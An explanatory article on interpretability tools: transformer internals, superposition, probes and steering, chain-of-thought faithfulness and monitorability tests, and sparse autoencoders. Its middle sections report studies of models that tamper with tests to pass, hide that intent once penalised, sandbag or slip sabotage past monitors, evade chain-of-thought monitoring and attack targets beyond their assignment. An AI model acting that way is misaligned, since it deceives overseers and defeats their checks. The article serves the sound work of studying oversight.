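# What interpretability tools show of a language model's reasoning, and what they miss

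## What can be read from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To make one, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs an automatic procedure that adjusts them over a vast amount of text until the network predicts well. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. No programmer writes the rules of the calculation, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers and users keep finding new abilities, some of them troublesome, years after a model's training has ended.

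Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside a network to explain how it produces its outputs. Much of the motive is oversight. For example, a bank that lets a model sort loan applications would want to know whether an applicant's gender played a part, and the model's own explanation may be unreliable.

### From one token to the next

A model processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. It has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. If the last token of a prompt is "Barack", the model first looks up the row for "Barack". This row, called the embedding, is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and it does not yet contain any information about the rest of the prompt.

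The vector then goes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For the position of "Barack", it computes a weight for every token up to that point, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the vector for "Barack". If the sentence began with a sister's name, information about her can reach this position only through attention. The second part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, passes each number in that list through a simple function (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length, and adds the result to the vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*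 (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for the numbers in the long middle list. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries.

Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it, so researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. The whole update fits on one line, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

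h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation, and most tools for studying a model's internals use activations.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. "Obama" will presumably get a high probability. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole process for each further token.

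Elhage and colleagues considered a model with no layers, which goes straight from the lookup to the scores. It can at best learn what tends to follow the current token, so it could still complete "Barack" with "Obama", but nothing earlier in the prompt would make any difference. Everything that depends on context happens in the layers. Because the layers only add to the original embedding, the scores are a sum of contributions from that embedding and from each component, leaving aside the final rescaling. A researcher can therefore measure how much a certain block in layer 40 raised the score of "Obama", but this doesn't show what the contribution meant.

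### Why single neurons rarely match single concepts

Most neurons that researchers inspect in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. Neurons that respond to a single concept, such as cats or legal language, seem to be the exception, so a list of the active neurons may not show which concepts are present. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of what may be going on: neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons can represent only three concepts this way, but a thousand neurons make 499,500 pairs.

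The unit of meaning would then be a pattern across many numbers. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, meaning a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one recognisable concept or function. The classic example comes from older work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a result close to "Paris", as if the difference between a country and its capital were a direction of its own. On this view an activation is a weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of a feature and each x is a measure of how strongly that feature is present. This additive form is a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of support. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and declined to commit to any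 of them. Finding the directions in a real model requires a second network that learns them from the first one's activations.

A space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions. Superposition is the idea that models store more features than that by letting their directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present at once, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

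Simple arithmetic shows why it matters that features are rare. The two dimensions can be drawn as a flat sheet, with the five features as arrows A to E from one point, 72 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along A, 0.31 along its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the other two arrows. A crude filter removes the four false readings by subtracting 0.31 from everything and setting negative results to zero, which leaves A at 0.69 and the rest at zero. If A and C are both present at strength 1, B, which lies between them, reads 0.62, while A and C read only 0.19 each. After the filter, only B is above zero, although it is not present. These false readings are called interference. It does little harm when few features are present at a time, and more when many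 are. In the theoretical models that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, a single linear readout that has to work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features.

The idea that large language models store features in superposition is popular but not settled. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) refers to "ample evidence" that neural networks do this, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models. The more cautious position seems right, because polysemantic neurons, the most visible sign of superposition, can have other causes. They can appear even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features. Some of the apparent overlap between concepts may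 also come from word forms with two meanings, to which *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) traces part of it. For example, a neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank".

Some neurons are readable, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that recur together in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. One group of six makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On most of the test prompts that ended in "an", switching off nearly all of the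 other 86,000 or so neurons in the same six layers hardly changed the prediction. Groups like this accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, so they partly explain a minority of cases. They handle simple functions such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. For concepts like deception or doubt, most researchers look for directions instead.

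### What counts as access

People who ask for access to a model's reasoning can mean quite different things by it.

A complete record of the computation is the easiest thing to get from a language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described neural networks to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as "lists of billions of numbers", all of which can be inspected by whoever runs the model. For a closed commercial system, that is the developer, and customers see only text. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, spoke of an "embarrassment of data" in an interview with the podcast host Yascha Mounk. Neuroscientists may need five years to examine a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can collect billions of signals from a model in minutes. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so one token produces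 about 459,000 neuron values and a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 459 million. These values aren't labelled with their meanings. Thomas Fel, speaking about models that process images, said in Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'* that the usual "black box" is closer to a glass box, and "we just don't know what it means yet".

Access can also mean reading what the model writes. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. The model generates it one ordinary token at a time by the procedure above. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so a partial sum it has written can affect the final result. According to Bau, models learn to do this because training rewards correct answers, and writing out intermediate steps helps a model reach them. Anyone can read a chain of thought, which is a great advantage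 over 459 million numbers. But it is still an output of the network, and it may leave out or misstate what produced the answer.

An overseer of the loan model would want to know which concepts the network represented while it processed an application, how it combined them, and which of them caused the decision. Only this knowledge should be called full access. The complete record already contains it in some form, since the decision was computed entirely from the numbers recorded there. The difficulty is interpreting those numbers, and recording more of them would not remove it.

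### What a model knows and what it uses

Bau reduces the problem to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?" Both verbs are figurative. A model knows something if a researcher can recover it from the activations, and uses it if changing that information would change the output.

In his example, a woman asks a model whether it denied her a loan because of her gender, and it replies that it doesn't know her gender. Training discourages models from admitting to bias, so the reply would probably be the same whether or not it was true. A researcher could start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the applicant's gender from the model's activations alone. The probe has to be simple because a large one might infer gender itself from faint traces of the applicant's wording, in which case its success wouldn't show that the model tracks gender. If a single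 direction in the activations is enough to distinguish men from women, that is much stronger evidence that the model does.

That answers the first question but not the second, because the model may hold the information without using it. Ferrando and colleagues note that, for probes in general, high accuracy shows a correlation but gives no evidence that the model relies on what the probe found. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to intervene. She keeps the income, the credit history and every other detail the same, changes the activation along the gender direction (x′ = x + αu, where u is the direction and α sets the size of the change), and lets the model finish. If refusals turn into approvals, gender affected the decision. This kind of intervention is called steering.

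If the direction u also carries information about occupation, the experiment changes two things at once, and a positive result doesn't show which one caused the effect. A negative result doesn't rule out that the network uses the information, since it may hold the same information in several places. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of the six neurons that handle "an" did almost nothing, while removing several together disrupted the prediction. Someone who tested the neurons only one at a time would have concluded that none of them was in use.

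Answering both of Bau's questions also falls a little short of full access. A researcher might establish that a model represents an applicant's gender and that this affects the decision, but not know how, whether through a guess about future income or by some other route. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* goes further by grading evidence on a scale that runs from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. Still, the two questions are a fair test of any method, and many methods can answer the first but reveal little about the second.

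There are five main ways of reading a model, and they hand the reader quite different things.

| Way of reading | Form of the output |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning (chain of thought) | Ordinary prose, which the model writes before its answer |
| Lists of active features (sparse autoencoder) | For each token, a list of features, usually with short labels, and a number for the strength of each |
| Traced computations (attribution graph) | A diagram for one prompt, with arrows from feature to feature and on to the output |
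| Readouts of unspoken words (Jacobian lens) | For each activation, a ranked list of words that it makes the model likely to say, now or later |
| Translated activations (natural language autoencoder) | For each activation, a description in plain language |

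## What the written chain of thought shows and omits

Bau told Mounk that most people consider a model's chain of thought "somewhat of a window" into what happens inside the model, but view it with some skepticism. Some developers show customers only a summary of it. How far to trust the full text depends largely on whether the model had to write it to reach its answer.

### Why long computations end up in text

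A standard language model runs each token through its layers once, and attention in each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Layer 40, for example, can use the output of layer 39 at earlier positions but not the output of layer 41. If each step in a computation needs the result of the previous one, a 96-layer model can perform only as many steps as 96 layers allow before it writes a token, however long the prompt. Lower layers can use a result from the top layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits of information.

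The limit is on the number of sequential steps, not the total amount of work. To find the largest of fifty numbers, a network can compare them in pairs, then compare the larger numbers from each pair, and so on, finishing in six rounds. Other problems can't be shortened this way, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeating this a hundred times. Each result depends on the one before it, and nobody has found a general way to skip ahead without knowing the prime factors of the fixed number. A model that writes down each remainder has only one easy step to do at a time.

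Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, by writing T intermediate tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without those tokens, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems. They also trained small transformers on repeated squaring and similar tasks, and those with few layers did far better when they wrote out the steps.

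In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and research institutes, made a case for overseeing models through their written reasoning. They argued that if a task is hard enough, the model has to use this reasoning as working memory, so a harmful plan that takes long reasoning should leave traces in the text. The argument shows that the information must pass through the tokens, but not that a person can read it there. Bau told Mounk that models drift between English, Chinese and other languages unless developers train them to keep the text readable, and that a model could use ordinary English words to encode something else.

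The argument also assumes a single pass through the layers for each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Each extra loop lengthens the chain of steps a model can complete without writing anything.

### Reasoning the answer depends on

Most questions people ask a chatbot are far from this limit, so a model may settle on an answer within one pass and then write an argument for it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) called this "CoT-as-rationalization" and distinguished it from "CoT-as-computation", where the model couldn't have reached the answer without the text. The loan model could presumably decide to refuse an applicant in one pass, and its paragraph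 about income and credit history might then be pure rationalisation. Planning an attack on a well-defended computer network involves much more reasoning, so a model would be more likely to need the text.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered version. The answer often changed on some tasks, which showed that the model was relying on the text, but rarely changed on others. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models relied on the text less, perhaps because they needed it less.

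An overseer might want a written chain of thought to have two properties, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning states the factors that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from what it writes. A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still monitorable. Suppose a model copies an answer from a leaked file and never mentions the file, but its reasoning jumps from a half-finished calculation to the exact solution. The reasoning is unfaithful, but the jump would make an attentive reader suspicious. Faithfulness matters most to an auditor who wants to know whether gender affected a loan decision. Emmons and colleagues argued that monitorability is enough for someone trying to stop a dangerous action while it is under way.

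### The hint experiments

The standard test of faithfulness is to add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the model reports using it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models' written explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models chose the option favoured by the prompt more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations justified the wrong answers on other grounds, and one of the 426 explanations checked mentioned the bias.

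Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Developers later trained models specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether the written reasoning of these models reveals more of what influenced their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to one option, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that option. They then checked how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and adjusted that rate for switches that would have happened by chance.

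The study used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as the user remarking that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others gave the model something it arguably shouldn't use, such as code that revealed how an automatic grader would mark the question, or a message that offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1, an open model from a Chinese company, in 39%. For the improper hints, the rates were 20% and 29%.

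Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens when it didn't mention the hint and about 1,440 when it did. In the cases where it didn't, the model often constructed a long argument for the hinted option.

The researchers then trained models in settings where a planted flaw let them earn full reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases. This suggests that reading the chain of thought is not a reliable way to catch such cheating during training.

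Hints are artificial, but the problem also turns up without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models ordinary comparison questions in both directions, for example whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a leaning towards "yes" came first. The rates varied a great deal:

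| Model | Question pairs with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the bottom of this table, is also the model whose chain of thought omitted three out of four hints. A model's faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

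### When the hint takes work to use

The hints in these experiments are very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without any working, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It made the hints harder, so that models had to work out what they implied before using them, and checked which ones the models could use without written reasoning. When a hint was too complicated to use that way, the models almost always worked through it in the text. Emmons and colleagues got the same result when they repeated earlier experiments with hints that required a calculation.

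One of Anthropic's findings seems to contradict this. Chen and colleagues tested an easier and a harder set of questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of acknowledging hints was 44% lower, in relative terms, on the harder set. But a hint is no harder to use when the question is harder, and if anything the model has more reason to rely on it. The difficulty of the step an overseer wants to see predicts whether the model discloses it. This explains both sets of results, but it leaves much less reason for reassurance, because a bias takes no effort to act on and written reasoning can therefore conceal it even when the task is difficult.

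Emmons and colleagues then tested whether models could hide reasoning they did need. The models managed it only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated rounds of optimisation against the monitor.

Ordinary training can apply that sort of optimisation by accident. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A second model that read its chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. Bau described a milder form of this effect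 to Mounk, in which a model tends to leave out of its reasoning what safety training has taught it to leave out of its answers.

### How much models solve without writing

If a written chain of thought is informative only about steps that a model can't do silently, it matters a great deal how much the model can do silently. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He gave models fairly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately, with no written steps. He then estimated how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American competition for secondary-school pupils, and calculated the human solving time at which each model got half the problems right. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, this was about 3.5 minutes. The figure had been doubling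 roughly every nine months.

The times are rough because Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate them rather than timing people. The problems also come from a single subject that models have practiced a great deal. Still, three and a half minutes of a good pupil's work is more than most people would guess from a system that must answer immediately. If the trend continued for another year, the figure would be close to nine minutes.

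Greenblatt also found that several recent models did better when the prompt repeated the problem a few times or included meaningless filler, such as a run of numbers. The extra tokens add no new information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. The longest chain of dependent steps stays the same. A long stretch of text can therefore help the model solve a problem even if its content looks empty.

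Later evidence from Anthropic supports this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, citing section 6.6.4.10 of the model's system card (the safety document published with a new model). He gives this as one reason his team at Anthropic has turned towards monitoring activations directly. The finding also applies to the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

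### Scoring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, published by OpenAI in December 2025, presents a set of tests meant to track monitorability from one model to the next. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's chain of thought and tries to establish something about what the first model did. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of OpenAI's evaluations, describes the three kinds of test.

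An intervention test resembles the hint experiments. Researchers run a question with and without an added influence to see what difference it makes, and the monitor judges whether the influence shows in the reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains that a process test uses a problem with only a few possible routes to a solution, so the monitor can look for steps the model must have taken. In an outcome-property test, the monitor tries to use the reasoning to predict a property of the final response, such as whether it is harmful.

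The basic score is sensitivity, the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by specificity, the share of innocent cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.72. One that flags every case has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls the product g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. It also notes that the score holds only for the monitor that produced it; a more capable monitor might detect more in the same text.

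Intervention tests have a complication, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 80 hinted runs that end in that answer, a share of 0.75. A monitor that finds signs of the hint in 60% of those runs has done better than it first appears. The version of the score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* corrects for this:

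score = min( P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 )

Here X = 1 means the hint was present, Y = 1 that the model gave the target answer, and Z = 1 that the monitor detected the hint's influence. R is the smallest share of those answers the hint can have caused, here 0.75, so the score is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. On this formula alone, a monitor that flagged everything would get the maximum score. To prevent this, OpenAI's composite score also counts how often the monitor correctly reports no influence, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes.

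These tests count only influences that change the outcome. *Learning to Be Monitored* explicitly excludes cases where an intervention affects the model's reasoning but not its answer. If a loan model considered an applicant's gender at length, then refused a loan it would have refused anyway, the case wouldn't count, though an auditor might well want to know about it.

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models of late 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Developers can often match the performance of a large model that reasons briefly by using a smaller one that reasons at length, which takes more computing power but leaves more to read. But a model that writes less isn't always harder to monitor. Google's DiffusionGemma, which drafts a block of text and refines it where most models write one token after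 another, wrote less than the ordinary Gemma model on every test in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and was about as monitorable.

At the end of 2025, the outlook for monitoring models' written reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI's researchers had found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, even at the largest scale then in use.

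### The decline in 2026

That changed with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so a model could score lower just by writing less. But Astra's score dropped at most lengths, which suggests that a monitor learns less from a given amount of its text.

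OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning when asked, for example by adding something, writing in a certain style or leaving something out. A high score is a concern because a model that can control its reasoning could alter it to mislead a monitor. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports the system card's results on more than 13,000 tasks. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

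This is a startling rise, but a model that can control its chain of thought isn't necessarily hiding its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports that the relationship between controllability and monitorability across twelve models varied with the type of instruction and the type of monitorability test. More worryingly, in one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought made it write a shorter one, even though the instructions didn't ask for any change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Financial Express adds that some successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained no chain of thought and consisted only of commands to software tools.

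When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that most of its evidence came from adversarial tests like these, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. If Astra isn't hiding messages this way, the serial argument still offers some protection, because Astra would have to do its concealed work in the few steps available without writing. OpenAI similarly concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The failure to find hidden messages is weaker evidence than the other findings, since a good code is designed to be hard to notice.

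The cause is disputed. According to Infobae, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that makes a model more capable but conceals some of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" without giving details. OpenAI says the technique, recurrent depth, explains little or none of the decline. The serial argument gives reason to worry about extra depth, but no public experiment separates its effect from that of a general increase in capability.

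The next version did not reverse the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

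### What sentences can express

Even so, investigators would be much worse off without the written reasoning. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt led an outside investigation, and according to Infobae he wrote that it would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts.

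A transcript can show the order of events, such as whether an agent discovered a password and later decided to use it, or formed the plan before it had the means. It can also express negation. "The client did not authorise access to this server" and "the client authorised access to this server" involve nearly the same concepts, so a list of those concepts, such as client, permission and server, could look much the same for both. Sentences also show which concept applies to which, and words like "because", "unless" and "after that" connect a decision to its reasons and to what should follow.

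In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to Financial Express. The model often recognised the limits of the task in its written reasoning and then went beyond them, which showed the institute that ignorance of the rules could not explain every case. This matters to an overseer because clearer instructions may not be enough for a model that understands the limits and exceeds them anyway. Clearer instructions did help, though, and the attacks became much rarer once the prompt stated that anything not listed was out of bounds.

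## How an activation becomes a list of active features

The Hugging Face investigators had text to analyze only because the agents wrote down their reasoning. A model computes activations whether or not it writes any reasoning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network with two layers, turns one of those activations into a short list of features, each with a strength. Researchers train the SAE on activations collected from the language model, without changing the language model itself.

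### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE relies on the idea that each activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions. Training has to find those directions, along with a way to tell which ones are present in a given activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version in two equations. In simplified notation, they are:

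z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The activation x is a list of d numbers. The SAE first subtracts b, another list of d numbers, which it learns in training. It then multiplies the result by the encoder E, a matrix with one row for each feature in the dictionary, to get one number per feature. Adding the list c shifts each of these numbers up or down, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The result, z, holds the strengths of all n features, where n is usually much larger than d. The decoder D is a matrix with one column per feature, which gives that feature's direction. The SAE multiplies each column by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds b back to get x̂, its reconstruction of x.

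Nothing so far keeps the list short. The older way of doing so is an L1 penalty, which makes strength expensive. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, which controls how heavily they are penalized. The SAE could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column of D to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

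Gao and colleagues used a simpler rule called top-k. The SAE keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no penalty and is just ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers can then set the length of the list directly by choosing k. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third rule, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any number below it to zero.

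There are more powerful methods than an SAE for breaking a list of numbers into a sparse sum. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried in *Towards Monosemanticity* that such methods might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's own feed-forward layers, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features. Researchers keep probes simple for much the same reason.

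A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single feature, which would explain nothing. SAE training also uses no labels for concepts such as cats, deception or grammar, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features match concepts that people recognise.

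### A worked example

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the steps. Suppose x = (3, 0.5, 2), the lists b and c are all zeros, the dictionary has four features, and the top-k rule allows two to be active.

| Feature | Direction (column of D) | Encoder row (row of E) | Reading for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
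| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.25, 0) | 0.625 |

The two largest readings belong to features 1 and 3, so z = (3, 0, 2, 0). The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2). The reconstruction error is (0, 0.5, 0), which has a squared length of 0.25. The squared length of x is 9 + 0.25 + 4 = 13.25, so the SAE has lost about 1.9% of it.

Feature 4 shows why the encoder needs weights of its own. If the SAE simply projected x onto feature 4's direction, the reading would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2, more than feature 3's reading of 2. The SAE would then keep features 1 and 4, rebuild x as (4.32, 1.76, 0), and lose the third entry. The encoder row in the table avoids this because it gives zero weight to the first entry of x, which feature 1 already accounts for.

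The L1 penalty, by contrast, would lead training to understate the feature strengths for the same activation. With λ = 2, the strengths 3 and 2 give a loss of 0.25 + 2 × 5 = 10.25. Understating them as 2 and 1 raises the error to 2.25 but lowers the penalty from 10 to 6, for a total of 8.25. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer top-k.

The 1.9% loss measures length and takes no account of meaning, so even a loss this small can leave out something important. Suppose feature 1 stands for authorisation, feature 2 for "not", and feature 3 for access to a server. If the model were processing the statement that the client had *not* authorised access, the list would include authorisation and access but omit "not". The model's later layers would still receive the whole of x, including the 0.5 that the list leaves out. SAEs for large models usually lose far more than 1.9%.

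### From thousands of features to millions

The first dictionaries came from very small models. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activations from this layer, and looked most closely at the one with 4,096. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the same approach at about the same time.

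One of Bricken's co-authors scored samples of features and neurons for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, above the 8 that the team regarded as quite interpretable.

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. But about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", or never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million usable features.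 Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, then trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and cut the share of dead features to 7%, partly by adding a loss term that trained dead features to predict the reconstruction error.

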